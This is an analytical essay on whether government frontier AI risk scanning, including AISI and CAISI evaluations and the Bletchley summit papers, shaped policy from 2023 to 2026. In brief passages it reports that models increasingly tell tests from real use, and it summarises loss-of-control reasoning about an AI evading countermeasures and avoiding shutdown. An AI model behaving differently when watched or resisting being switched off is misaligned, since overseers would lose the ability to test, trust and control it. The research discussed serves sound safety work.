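# Has government scanning of frontier AI risks shaped policy? The evidence from 2023 to 2026

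## What frontier AI risk scanning is, and what would count as influence

Frontier AI risk scanning is work by governments and international bodies to learn early what the most capable AI models can do and which dangers may follow. Decision-makers receive the results as papers, test reports and expert reviews. The United Kingdom began publishing such material in October 2023, shortly before it hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The United States, the United Nations, and an expert group with nominees from more than 30 countries and international bodies have since produced their own. All of this material is meant to inform decisions, but it is harder to establish whether it has changed any.

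In a hypothetical case, a health minister receives a report in March from government testers who found that a new AI model can guide an untrained person through breaking into the kind of computer network that hospitals run. In September, the minister orders every hospital to keep copies of its patient records offline. The timing suggests that the report influenced the order but does not prove it. The minister may never have read the report, may have promised the order in January, or may have acted because criminals shut down a hospital abroad in June.

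### Basic terms

The UK government's *Frontier AI* (2023), a discussion paper for the Bletchley summit, defines frontier AI as general-purpose models that can do many kinds of work and are at least as capable as the best models of the day. In 2023 these were mainly large language models, the text-trained systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. The definition excludes powerful but narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The models that qualify change as the technology improves, so findings about frontier AI can become outdated within months.

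Foresight is the wider practice of studying possible futures to inform present decisions. Its tools include scenarios, which describe what the future might be like, and horizon scanning, the systematic search for early signs of change that may matter to an organisation's decisions. Official definitions differ on how far ahead to look. *A brief guide to futures thinking and foresight*, the Government Office for Science's guidance for British officials, places the threats and opportunities "beyond the Parliamentary term", which in Britain can mean five years away. In the OECD's *Futures and foresight*, scanners start from present signals of change and ask what they might lead to. The OECD's definition fits AI better because much can happen in the field before the next election.

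A capability evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, for example in cyber attack or biology. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes several methods, the simplest of which is a set of questions that software marks automatically. In more demanding tests, an AI agent (a model with tools that can carry out many steps by itself) works in a simulated environment such as a mock computer network. Uplift studies measure how much models help people do a task. In one, non-experts who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Pre-deployment testing is the evaluation of a model before its developer releases it.

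### Why a test of today's model can serve as scanning

Horizon scanning is supposed to give notice of what is coming. Evaluations measure what models can do now, but they can also serve this purpose, partly because testers often see a model before anyone else does. An evaluation can therefore show capabilities that a hospital, for example, will not encounter until later. The AI Security Institute (AISI), which the British government founded as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed in February 2025, tests leading systems before their public release. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models.

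The notice is longer for models that anyone can download. AISI put the gap between the best closed and open models at four to eight months, so a result on a closed model also gives some warning of what will soon be freely available.

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open model, shows how evaluators use test scores to estimate how many months one model lags another. CAISI assumed that a model *i* with capability θᵢ correctly answers a question *j* of difficulty δⱼ with probability σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is an S-shaped function that converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the question's difficulty therefore succeeds half the time. CAISI fitted this formula to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks and gave each model a single score, on a scale where 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. It judged that V4 Pro performed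 about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. If that gap holds, testing the best American model today shows what a Chinese open model will be able to do in about eight months.

Repeated tests also show a trend. In December 2025 the AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete unaided, measured by the time a human expert would need, was doubling roughly every eight months. At that pace, task length would grow about 180-fold over a five-year parliament. In 2026 AISI reported that the doubling had sped up.

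AISI asked readers not to treat its trends report as a forecast, but hoped it would show where capabilities "might be heading". The trends can fairly be read as evidence from which readers have to make their own predictions. Readers also have to allow for tests that miss capabilities. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observed that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release. A model's success in a controlled test also does not establish how it would perform against a real network with people defending it.

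### The main products since 2023

A scanning product is any paper, test result, review or briefing in which a public or international body reports emerging AI capabilities or risks to decision-makers. The Bletchley discussion paper came with an annex, *Future risks of frontier AI*, in which the UK's Government Office for Science set out five scenarios for 2030. The summit also led to the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the research by independent experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released the newest product, its *Preliminary Report*, five days before governments were due to meet in Geneva to discuss AI governance.

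| Product | Date | Producer | Intended readers | Does it disclaim policy advice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley papers: *Frontier AI* and its annex | October 2023 | UK government | Summit participants and policymakers | Partly: neither paper is government policy, and the annex sets out no policy responses |
| AISI's model evaluations | Since November 2023 | AI Security Institute | UK and allied governments, AI companies | No general disclaimer |
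| *International AI Safety Report* | January 2025 and February 2026, with shorter updates in between | Bengio and colleagues | Policymakers | Yes: no specific recommendations |
| CAISI's model evaluations | Published examples: September 2025 and May 2026 | CAISI | US government, developers and, for some results, the public | No disclaimer in the published DeepSeek results |
| *Frontier AI Trends Report* | December 2025 | AI Security Institute | Policymakers, industry and the public | Yes: no policy recommendations intended |
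| *Preliminary Report* | 1 July 2026 | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | All governments, first of all those meeting in Geneva | No disclaimer on its launch page |

These disclaimers do not rule out influence. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the press release for AISI's trends report, says the report "is not intended to make policy recommendations". In the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), published the same day, officials promised to use the report to inform policy decisions. Both statements can be true, since a minister can act on a finding that came without advice. But a later law cannot copy recommendations from a product that makes none, so any borrowing has to show up in smaller things, such as a definition, a list of risks or a number.

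### Three kinds of use

People who study how officials use research commonly distinguish instrumental, conceptual and symbolic use. The health minister can illustrate each of them.

Use is instrumental when a finding directly changes a particular decision. The minister had no plans for hospital records, read in March that a novice with an AI model could break in, and ordered the offline copies as a result.

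Use is conceptual when a finding changes how decision-makers understand a problem without settling a particular decision. Suppose the minister orders nothing, but she now assumes that anyone might attempt an attack on a hospital, whereas she used to think of such attacks as the work of a few skilled gangs. A year later, this affects how she judges a budget request for network security, though she may have forgotten where the idea came from. Conceptual use is probably the kind that broad reviews are best placed to achieve, but it is also the hardest to document because it need not result in a decision.

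In symbolic use, someone cites a finding to justify a decision already made or wanted for other reasons. Here the minister promised the offline copies in January, met resistance from the finance ministry, and cited the report to her colleagues in April. The report may have helped her win the argument, but she did not get the idea from it.

Real cases are rarely this clear. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in the announcement that the results showed why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The White House had already told CAISI to study Chinese models and made American leadership a goal in its AI plan, so his statement looks like symbolic use of the evaluation. But the measurements could still be accurate, and another official might have used them to decide which software to buy.

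### Six tests of influence

To tell these uses apart in practice, one can put six questions to each case.

1. Order in time: did the product reach the decision-makers before they decided?
2. Access: did the people who decided receive it, read it or hear a briefing on it?
3. Citation: did they refer to it in the decision or in the debate around it?
4. Content carried over: does the decision contain something that came from the product?
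5. Testimony: do people who took part say that it mattered?
6. What would have happened otherwise: would the decision have been different, or later, without it?

Timing is most useful for ruling out influence. A report that a government first saw in March cannot have caused an order signed in February. But a government may see a report before its publication date. Representatives of more than 30 countries and international organisations review a draft of the *International AI Safety Report* before it is published, so some governments may know its contents well before the public does.

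A citation is weak evidence that a report influenced policy, because ministers also cite reports symbolically, to support decisions they have already made. Suppose they cite a report in eight out of ten cases where it changed their decision, and in six out of ten where they had already made up their minds. A citation then multiplies the odds of real influence by 8/6, or about 1.3. Someone who thought influence was 50% likely before finding the citation should raise that estimate to only 57%.

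A policy's content can be much stronger evidence of influence if it is unusual enough. Many people recommend offline copies, so including them in the order is weak evidence. But if the testers found that a break-in took eleven hours, and the order then requires a fresh copy every eleven hours, it is hard to think where else the number came from.

Even if the minister's case passes the first five tests, it leaves open what she would have done without the report. The report arrived in March, six months before the order. Her diary records a briefing on it, the order cites it and borrows its eleven-hour figure, and she tells an interviewer that it changed her mind. All of this is good evidence that the report played a part. But in June, criminals shut down a hospital abroad. Her officials may already have had a plan for offline copies, and after such an attack almost any minister might have signed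 it. In that case, the attack prompted the order and the report contributed only the figure. Her own testimony cannot settle the matter, because she too can only guess what she would have done.

It helps to ask the counterfactual question about one feature of the decision at a time. Without the report, there might have been no order, the same order a year later, or an order in September with a different interval between copies, and the report's influence would be very different in each case. Evidence about which is right could include a draft from before March, a record of who had been blocking the measure and when they gave way, or the actions of a neighbouring country that saw the same attack in June but had no such report. This evidence can't show for certain what would have happened, so a sensible verdict on a real case will usually be a degree of confidence that the report had a particular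 effect.

### Advice in secret

All six tests depend on records, but outsiders can see few records of much of the scanning of frontier AI. The AI Security Institute acknowledged in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that for its first two years it had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. CAISI's agreements with developers allow testing in classified settings. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the American centre had been renamed CAISSI and had stopped publishing any of its research.

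If the testers had sent the health minister their finding in a classified note, her order would cite only the attack abroad. Her public diary would show no briefing, she would mention none in interviews, and her officials might round eleven hours to twelve to hide the source. An outsider would find nothing to satisfy the tests of access, citation, content or testimony, even if the note had determined her decision. The public record therefore tends to understate the influence of bodies that advise mostly in private, and a lack of visible traces is only weak evidence that they had none. It is stronger evidence when the product was a public paper for a summit whose declaration anyone can read.

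## What evaluations of earlier government foresight lead one to expect

How likely a report is to have influenced a decision depends partly on how often similar reports have done so. Governments ran foresight programmes for decades before frontier AI, mostly to set research priorities or prepare for slow-moving problems such as flooding, and researchers have studied whether those programmes changed anything. The evidence suggests which effects are common and what makes them more likely, but it is too thin to yield a success rate.

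*The impact of foresight on innovation policy-making* (Havas, Schartinger and Weber, 2010) found usable evaluations of only four national programmes. *Impact of technology foresight* (Harper, 2013) covered more countries, but most of the evaluations it found were light and some relied heavily on self-review. *Evaluation of national foresight activities* (Georghiou and Keenan, 2006) compared British, German and Hungarian cases and concluded that no single method of evaluation suits every programme, because foresight is only one of several influences on policy and its effects depend on the setting.

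*The impact and value of the Foresight research programme* (Dunleavy, Bastow and Tinkler, 2008) examined eight projects on behalf of the British government unit that had run them. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee took evidence on horizon scanning across government in 2013 and 2014.

| Work examined | Who judged it, and when | Where the evidence came from |
|---|---|---|
| UK Foresight Programme from 2002 | PREST, a research institute at Manchester Business School, 2006 | Stakeholders and the teams that ran the projects |
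| Eight UK Foresight projects | Dunleavy and colleagues, 2008 | 50 interviews, web surveys, web and press searches, the programme's own one-year reviews |
| Hungary's programme, 1997–2001 | An international panel, 2004 | Interviews and a survey with 62 responses |
| Sweden's second programme, 2002–2004 | An international team, 2005 | Interviews, including with civil servants |
| Malta's programme, 2002–2004 | Harper and Luke Georghiou, 2005 | An analysis of the process against goals set in advance |
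| UK government horizon scanning | House of Commons committee, 2014 | Ministers, officials, academies, consultants, Shell and an Oxford research school |

### What the evaluators found

The British government relaunched its Foresight Programme in 2002 as a series of projects on single subjects. PREST evaluated the programme and concluded, as quoted by Harper, that it had "directly informed national policies and programmes". Havas and colleagues report more modest details from the same evaluation. The main immediate effects were that more people recognised the topics as important and that experts met officials and others they had not worked with before. Where public bodies changed their plans, they mostly added new areas of work to existing programmes.

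Dunleavy and colleagues found consistent, major effects for two of the eight projects, those on flooding and obesity. They struggled to find any specific, major effect on government from four others, on cognitive systems, brain science, online trust and the electromagnetic spectrum. A researcher told them that the Department for Transport had built the transport project's scenarios into its business planning, but they could find nobody at the department to confirm it.

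Flooding is the best-documented success. The environment ministry used the April 2004 report in its long-term strategy, and civil servants told Dunleavy and colleagues that it had partly influenced the Treasury's later decision to raise spending on flood risk to £800 million a year. But the Treasury had already granted a high level of flood funding in 2002, and according to Havas and colleagues, the project helped to secure that level in the 2004 spending review. The report therefore probably helped to protect existing funding before it helped to increase it, which is still instrumental use but a smaller effect than the £800 million suggests.

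Sweden's programme had less success. Civil servants said that its final report appeared too late to influence the government's Research Bill, and that they had no time to work through piles of similar documents. Some readers also thought the report was party-political. Havas and colleagues conclude from the Swedish evaluation that the programme had little direct influence on political decisions. Harper, describing the same evaluation, credits the programme with a major shift in national policy towards applied research. But the government was preparing the bill and a national innovation strategy at the same time, so the shift may only have coincided with the programme. The civil servants' comments about the report's timing make Havas and colleagues' conclusion more plausible.

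In Hungary, the people who answered the panel's survey valued longer-term thinking and cooperation across disciplines most, and thought the programme had done little to redirect research. Yet the programme's ideas, and sometimes exact passages from its reports, later appeared in government documents on subjects such as transport, health and the environment. The panel attributed this to a "reservoir of knowledge" left by the programme, which officials drew on through personal contacts or because a usable text was at hand when they had to write a policy. The copied passages are strong evidence that the programme supplied some of the wording, but they don't show whether the policies would have been different without it.

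Malta's organisers set out to get specific text into the National Development Plan, and the 2005 analysis concluded that they had met their objectives. But the field is small. Harper, who co-wrote that analysis, worked for the Malta Council for Science and Technology, and Georghiou was also the first author of the Hungarian panel's report.

In the Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2013), Jon Day, the senior official who had reviewed horizon scanning across the British government, told MPs that much of it had no particular customer. He said scanners chose their own subjects, and their finished papers were "thrown over the wall" to policy staff with no arrangement for following them up. A senior academic had told him that governments had tried to revive the practice nine or ten times since about the 1950s and failed every time.

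UK Parliament's *Flawed 'horizon scanning' programme an 'echo chamber' for Government views* (2014) reports the committee's view that the Foresight Unit had had relatively little impact on policy, largely because it sat in the business department, away from the centre of government. Many of the witnesses practised or oversaw foresight themselves, so the inquiry is better evidence of how scanners and policy staff worked together than of which decisions changed. The Government Office for Science's *Foresight projects* lists the new programme that Day led from the Cabinet Office as ended.

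### Why officials use some research and ignore the rest

Davies and Nutley (2015), in *Guidance in the Development of New Empirical Research*, criticise the attention given to a common picture of research use, in which an official facing a decision searches for evidence, weighs it and applies it. They draw on Carol Weiss, an American evaluation scholar who studied how government officials use social research.

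Weiss (1979), in *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, distinguished seven meanings of the claim that policymakers use research. Two are instrumental, in that someone exploits an opportunity created by a discovery, or officials with a problem look for the missing fact. In the third, officials consult many groups, of which researchers are only one. Two more are largely symbolic, in that politicians use findings as ammunition or cite research in progress as a reason not to act yet. The hospital minister in the earlier example could delay in this way by ordering another study of AI cyber attacks. The sixth, which Weiss called enlightenment, is conceptual use that builds up slowly from many studies.

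Her seventh meaning treats research as part of the intellectual life of a society, so that the same concerns shape both research and policy. This makes influence hard to prove. If public worry about floods leads one official to commission a report and another to raise the flood budget, the report will seem to have caused the increase even if it had no effect. According to an official assessment of the early British programme, quoted by Havas and colleagues, "some or all of the successful outcomes might very well have transpired" without it, at least in part or later. Havas and colleagues add that the people who advise ministries often lead the foresight work too, so an idea can reach a minister through both. In the programme's defence, they argue that a vision many groups have worked out together is more likely to lead to action than the same idea held by one adviser.

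Weiss argued in 1977 that officials use research more to understand problems (conceptual use) than to choose solutions (instrumental use). Conaway, a specialist in education research who recommends Weiss's article, thinks conceptual use is probably far more common.

Cash, Clark and colleagues (2003) argue in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* that scientific advice needs salience, credibility and legitimacy at once to be effective. Salience means that the information bears on a choice the user faces, credibility that the user trusts the science, and legitimacy that the user thinks the process was fair and took account of the interests of those affected. In a working paper on water management, farming research, fisheries and El Niño forecasts, Cash and colleagues add that different audiences value these qualities differently and that strengthening one can weaken another. Sweden's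 report came too late to be salient to anyone drafting the Research Bill, and its reputation for partisanship damaged its credibility and legitimacy. A minister's close involvement would have helped with the timing, but might have made the report look more partisan.

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon explained why timing matters so much by describing three largely independent streams. Problems gain and lose attention, specialists develop proposals, and the political mood and the people in office change. A policy window opens when the three come together, often briefly, and gives supporters of a proposal a chance to attach it to a current problem. Some windows open on a schedule, as with a budget or the renewal of a law, and others follow a disaster or an election. On this account, a report that changes nothing on publication may still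 matter if someone has it ready when a window opens, which is roughly what happened in Hungary.

### Five expectations

These findings and theories suggest five expectations for scanning products on frontier AI, with uneven support.

1. Effects on understanding and networks are commoner than effects on specific decisions. This has the best support. It fits Weiss's account of research in general, and the evaluators of the British, Hungarian and Swedish programmes all found more learning and new contacts than changed policies. Part of the difference may come from when they looked. An evaluator can see a new network at once, while a decision may take years, and PREST studied the British programme while it was still running.

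2. Work with a named decision-maker as its client reaches further. Havas and colleagues call an interested customer, able to absorb the results, a precondition for any effect on policy. A minister's personal involvement in Britain probably led civil servants to spend more time on the findings. Dunleavy and colleagues observed that the projects with major effects had mostly found a natural home in one department. By 2006, as the Foundation for Science and Technology (2006) recorded, ownership by a minister was already among the criteria for choosing projects. But a minister who agrees to own a project may already want to act on its subject. A client may therefore mark out the cases where action was likely anyway, as well as helping to bring it about.

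3. Reach rises when an event makes the subject urgent. The main source is Kingdon. The evaluations show that timing matters, but mostly for scheduled windows: the British teams finished their flooding and obesity reports just before the government published major strategies, and the Swedish report missed its bill. The best example of an event is the British project on infectious diseases, which followed crises and new government priorities and was one of the few with lasting effects in government. One project is not much to go on, so the claim about events, as opposed to good timing in general, is partly conjecture.

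4. Near-term findings with an action attached are used more than long-range scenarios. This is conjecture. Havas and colleagues do describe a trade-off between long-term thinking and immediate effect, and argue that only carefully formulated proposals win the attention of decision-makers. A consultant told Dunleavy and colleagues that "reading other people's scenarios is notoriously boring". But the flooding project looked 30 to 100 years ahead and the obesity project 40 years, and these were the two most influential of the eight. In Hungary, the government carried out few of the programme's many recommendations, yet its National Development Plan relied heavily on the programme's broad visions of the future. A department with a strategy to write may matter more than a short time horizon.

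5. Reported impact comes mostly from producers and participants, so it probably overstates the real effect. The first half is well supported. The Foresight unit commissioned the review by Dunleavy and colleagues, and PREST relied partly on project teams. The Norwegian Research Council evaluated its own foresight work. Meissner (2012), as Harper describes his study, surveyed the managers of national exercises, and even he concluded that their long-term benefit could not yet be proved. The second half is an inference. The unconfirmed claim about transport supports it, but most of the officials and other users whom Dunleavy and colleagues interviewed backed up what researchers had told them. Early evaluations can also miss slow effects. Overstatement is therefore most likely where a producer takes credit for a particular decision, and less likely where the claim is that officials came to see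 a problem differently.

### Where frontier AI may differ

Frontier AI changes much faster than floods or obesity. Hungary's first science and innovation strategy cited the foresight programme's visions in March 2007, about six years after the programme ended. That delay would be too long for a specific AI test result, because the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete doubles in well under a year. Officials will have to use such a result within months or not at all, although a general idea, such as that novices can now attempt skilled attacks, could stay useful for much longer. Speed also eases the conflict between long-term foresight and short political terms, because a minister may still be in office when the predicted problem arrives.

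AI companies hold much of the evidence about frontier risks. The British foresight teams commissioned reviews from academics, who could work largely from published science, but a government that wants to test an unreleased AI model needs its developer's cooperation. That gives developers some control over what officials learn and may lead readers to doubt that the results are independent. Developers can also fix weaknesses that government testers report, with no decision needed from ministers. Such effects could be common but hard to see. PREST had trouble tracing foresight's influence on industry because firms rarely record it in public documents.

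Finally, some of the scanners now work inside government and run the tests themselves. By the MPs' reasoning about the Foresight Unit, being close to decision-makers should help them and result in fewer reports without a customer. But Havas and colleagues advise that political support for foresight should be both "strong" and "distant", because a programme too close to politicians can lose its intellectual independence, and then its readers' trust. A testing body inside government may therefore find it hard to publish a result that a minister dislikes.

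## Setting an agenda: the papers written for the Bletchley summit

A scanning product sets an agenda when it changes what decision-makers discuss. If the health minister's report on AI break-ins leads the cabinet to spend an hour on hospital networks, it has influenced the agenda even if the cabinet then does nothing. This kind of influence is easy to claim, because a government that publishes a paper before a meeting can nearly always point to a later discussion of the same subject. But the claim is wrong if the subject was already on the agenda.

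The papers that the UK government published before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park provide a fairly good test of whether risk scanning shaped policy, because the organisers had written down their plans for the summit a month earlier. Anything in the summit's conclusions that appears in the papers but not in those plans may have come from the papers.

### What the papers contained

The UK government published three papers on its website on 25 October 2023, a week before the summit opened. Its press release, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, lists them as a main discussion paper, a paper on security risks up to 2025, and a paper on longer-term risks with scenarios for 2030. The government added a fourth paper, a full report on the scenarios, only in April 2025, so delegates at Bletchley had only the short version of them.

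Eight outside experts commented on the discussion paper, including Yoshua Bengio, Paul Christiano (known for his work on keeping AI under human control) and Arvind Narayanan (a computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI). The UK government stressed that the text did not represent the experts' views. Officials sorted the risks into three groups: societal harms (such as job losses and bias), misuse (such as cyber attacks, weapons and disinformation) and loss of control. They expected rapid progress to continue for several years because developers were still adding computing power and data and finding better algorithms. But they thought nobody could reliably predict which abilities a larger model would gain.

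They reasoned that loss of control would require an AI system with both a disposition to reduce human control and the ability to succeed against countermeasures. They saw early signs of relevant abilities in existing models, but not enough to pose a significant risk. They reported that many experts thought the danger very unlikely, while many others thought it a real possibility that could be catastrophic. They concluded that the risks needed more research, and said they aimed to discuss risks "in order to galvanize action to mitigate them".

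The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* draws on intelligence assessments, research and expert opinion. Officials looked only about 18 months ahead and left out military uses. They used "unlikely" to mean a probability of 25–35% and "almost certain" to mean 95–100%. They expected generative AI to amplify existing risks more than create new ones, and ranked cybercrime and other digital threats as the most likely and most damaging. They were almost certain that unanticipated threats would emerge and that the technology would let less skilled people carry out attacks previously beyond them, but thought it unlikely to automate hacking fully by 2025.

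Between April and September 2023, the Government Office for Science consulted more than 50 experts for its paper on future risks. The UK government admitted that the deadlines it set them were often "unreasonable". The experts' estimates of when artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most intellectual work) might arrive ranged from 2025 to 2070 to never. The office noted that many of those who expected it soon had a commercial interest in the technology. It found "insufficient evidence to rule out" that future frontier AI could threaten humanity's existence, but said many experts thought this highly unlikely, because an AI system would have to outpace countermeasures, gain control over critical systems and avoid being switched off.

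The same office built its scenarios from five uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who controls it and can use it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how far countries cooperate. Taking two extreme outcomes for each gives 32 combinations. According to the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), the team discarded implausible or incoherent combinations, leaving 13, and then asked experts to vote for the five most diverse and informative. In one of the five, open-source developers release highly autonomous AI that terrorists try to use to make biological weapons. In another, AI makes little progress and investors lose interest.

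The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* (2024) leaves new government interventions out of its scenarios so that policymakers can try out their own ideas in each one. It also leaves out any largely benign future. The report acknowledges that experts developed and reviewed the scenarios "swiftly" to feed into the summit, and might have missed some evidence or points of view.

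### What the government had already decided

The government had made most of its choices about the summit before delegates could read any of these papers.

| Date in 2023 | Step |
|---|---|
| April | The Government Office for Science starts its research on future risks |
| 7 June | The government announces the summit; its AI taskforce already exists |
| 4 September | The government publishes five objectives for the summit |
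| 25 September | The organisers publish an introduction that sets out the summit's focus |
| 16 October | The organisers publish the programme |
| 25 October | The government publishes the three papers |
| 26 October | Sunak announces the AI Safety Institute and says he will propose an international scientific report |
| 1 November | 28 countries and the European Union agree the Bletchley Declaration |
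| 2 November | The countries agree to support the scientific report |

The UK government's announcement of 7 June, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, gives some idea of what prompted the summit. Officials referred to a public warning a week earlier, in which leading experts compared the danger from AI to that from pandemics and nuclear weapons. They also mentioned that the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had met the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic in May and had discussed AI with the other G7 leaders.

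The taskforce had £100 million in funding by then. Its work was to include research on AI safety, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. The government renamed the taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce in September. The published papers therefore cannot have caused either the summit or the taskforce.

The papers cannot have caused the AI Safety Institute either. Sunak, in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), presented the papers and announced the institute on the same morning, which left no time to design a new public body in response to them. He said the institute would test new types of AI for everything from bias to the most extreme risks. His reasons were that AI companies should not be "marking their own homework" and that only governments could properly assess risks to national security. He described the institute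 as a further step made possible by the taskforce, and said that companies had already given Britain privileged access to their models. The discussion paper makes a related argument, that governments had little capacity to check AI models independently, but the taskforce was already building that capacity.

The other proposal in the speech was for an international panel, inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, to write a "State of AI Science" report. Sunak argued that countries could not work together on the risks without a shared understanding of them. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) records that the countries at Bletchley agreed a week later to support such a report, which became the *International AI Safety Report*. The British technology department commissioned Bengio to lead it.

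The papers may have helped a little here. They showed that officials could assemble a review of the field in a few months, and Bengio had just worked with the department as a reviewer. Evaluators of earlier foresight programmes found new contacts of this kind more often than any other effect. But Bengio had won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and sat on a scientific advisory board at the United Nations, so he would have been a natural choice anyway. A "shared understanding" of the risks had also been the first of the summit's objectives since 4 September.

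### What carried over into the summit's conclusions

*AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government's introduction to the event, describes the organisers' plans. The surviving web version was updated on 31 October but still refers to events in early October as yet to come, so its account of the summit's focus probably dates from September. The table compares the introduction with the October papers and with two texts from the summit, both published by the UK government: *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) and *AI Safety Summit 2023: Roundtable Chairs' Summaries*, which covers the eight discussions on the first day.

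| Idea | Introduction, September | Papers, October | Declaration | Roundtable summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI defined by comparison with today's best models | Yes | Yes | Yes | No definition |
| Dangerous narrow AI included | Yes | Mostly excluded | Yes | No |
| Misuse and loss of control | Yes, as the summit's two main subjects | Yes, alongside societal harms | Yes | Yes, with a roundtable on each |
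| Disinformation | Left to other forums | Yes, under misuse | Yes, as a risk that frontier AI may amplify | Only as election disruption |
| "Catastrophic" harm | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Possible existential threat from future AI | No | Yes, with experts' doubts | No | Yes |
| Job losses | Left to other forums | Yes | No | No |
| Concentration of power in a few companies | No | Yes | No | Briefly |

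The Declaration's main categories were all in the organisers' September plan. Like the plan, the Declaration includes narrow systems with dangerous capabilities, whereas the discussion paper sets aside powerful narrow systems such as AlphaFold. This suggests that diplomats worked from the plan rather than the discussion paper.

There is also direct evidence that some ideas in the papers came from the summit plans. The Government Office for Science wrote that it was using "the Government's chosen definition" of frontier AI, which means someone else in government had chosen it. The discussion paper opens with the same sentence about a technological revolution as the introduction.

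The definition probably draws partly on the industry's own. The organisers said they had built on definitions used by companies and civil society groups. In July, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* quotes its definition of frontier models as those that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". The British definition uses "match or exceed" but is otherwise very close.

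Only a few ideas appear in the papers and the summit's conclusions but not in the September plan. In the Declaration, these are the word "catastrophic" and the link between frontier AI and disinformation. Both were too common to be strong evidence that the papers influenced the Declaration. Researchers had been calling AI risks catastrophic for years, and many of the governments at Bletchley had elections coming up, which gave them their own reason to worry about disinformation.

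The roundtable on loss of control, chaired by Singapore's minister Josephine Teo, provides much better evidence. Its summary repeats 20 consecutive words from the sentence about an existential threat in the Government Office for Science's paper. This is the same kind of evidence as the eleven-hour interval in the health minister's order. Whoever wrote the summary must have had the paper, a draft of it or a briefing based on it.

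The roundtable summary repeats the Government Office for Science paper's statement that there is insufficient evidence to rule out an existential threat from AI, but omits the next sentence, which says that many experts thought such a threat highly unlikely. The repeated statement is a weak claim, compatible with a probability of one in three or one in a million. In place of the experts' view, the summary calls the question "an active discussion among AI researchers". It keeps some caution, saying that current models pose no existential risk and that AI able to escape human control might never exist. But it then suggests that governments might consider limits on some frontier development, or even a pause, which the Government Office for Science had not proposed.

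It is less clear whether the sentence reflects what people said in the room. The British government published the summaries after discussing their main points with the chairs, and its officials may have copied the sentence from their own briefing papers. The borrowing therefore shows that the paper influenced the summit's written record, but only suggests that it influenced the conversation.

### Did the papers cause the agenda or express it?

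The papers also pass the tests of citation and testimony, though the evidence for both comes from the British government. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) cited the discussion paper as "an initial step" towards a shared understanding of the risks. A week after the summit, ministers went further, saying in UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that the discussion paper and demonstrations by the Frontier AI Taskforce had informed attendees, who then recognised misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability as particularly pressing.

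The statement came from the department that had organised the summit, and those three concerns match the subjects of the first three roundtables. Delegates invited to discuss a risk will usually agree that it deserves discussion. If some did change their minds, the demonstrations may have persuaded them more than the paper did. The Declaration was also ready for agreement on the first day, and Sunak's representatives had been talking to other countries since early September, so diplomats had presumably settled most of its wording beforehand.

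Drafts of the papers may have influenced ministers months before publication, which is harder to rule out. The Government Office for Science began its research in April, before the government announced the summit, and several departments contributed to the scenarios. The paper on security risks cannot have been finished before July, because one of its charts includes Threads, a social network that Meta launched that month, but the intelligence assessments behind it may have been older. The same 18-word description of AI-assisted cyber attacks appears in both this paper and the discussion paper, so officials were evidently sharing text within government before they published anything.

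If ministers saw such material in the spring or summer, it could have strengthened their interest in frontier risks, but it is unlikely to have created it. The government had other strong prompts at the time, including the experts' public warning and the meeting with the heads of the three companies. The papers also describe a wider range of dangers than the organisers chose to focus on. If ministers had taken their agenda from the drafts, bias, job losses and market power would probably have had a larger place in it.

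On this evidence, the summit would very probably have taken place and covered the same main risks without the published papers. Their most likely effects were to supply some wording, give delegates a common text, and lend official and scientific support to an agenda the government had already chosen. The last of these is symbolic use. Sunak said the reports gave "a stark warning" and included an assessment by the intelligence community, although the published paper lists intelligence assessments as only one of several kinds of source. He then used the warning to explain plans that were already complete.

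Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, needed the papers by a fixed date. But he had decided to act before he received the published work, so his interest in it is poor evidence that it influenced him.

### The dispute over present harms

Many critics accepted that the summit had set an agenda but thought it was the wrong one. Matt Davies and Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, listed bias alongside misuse among the considerable risks of AI in *Seizing the 'AI moment'* (2023), which was published before the organisers released their introduction. Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* reported after Rishi Sunak's speech that experts still saw too much focus on speculative catastrophes and too little on harm that AI was already causing. The University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023) quotes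 the engineer Lionel Tarassenko as saying that extrapolation is "a very inexact process".

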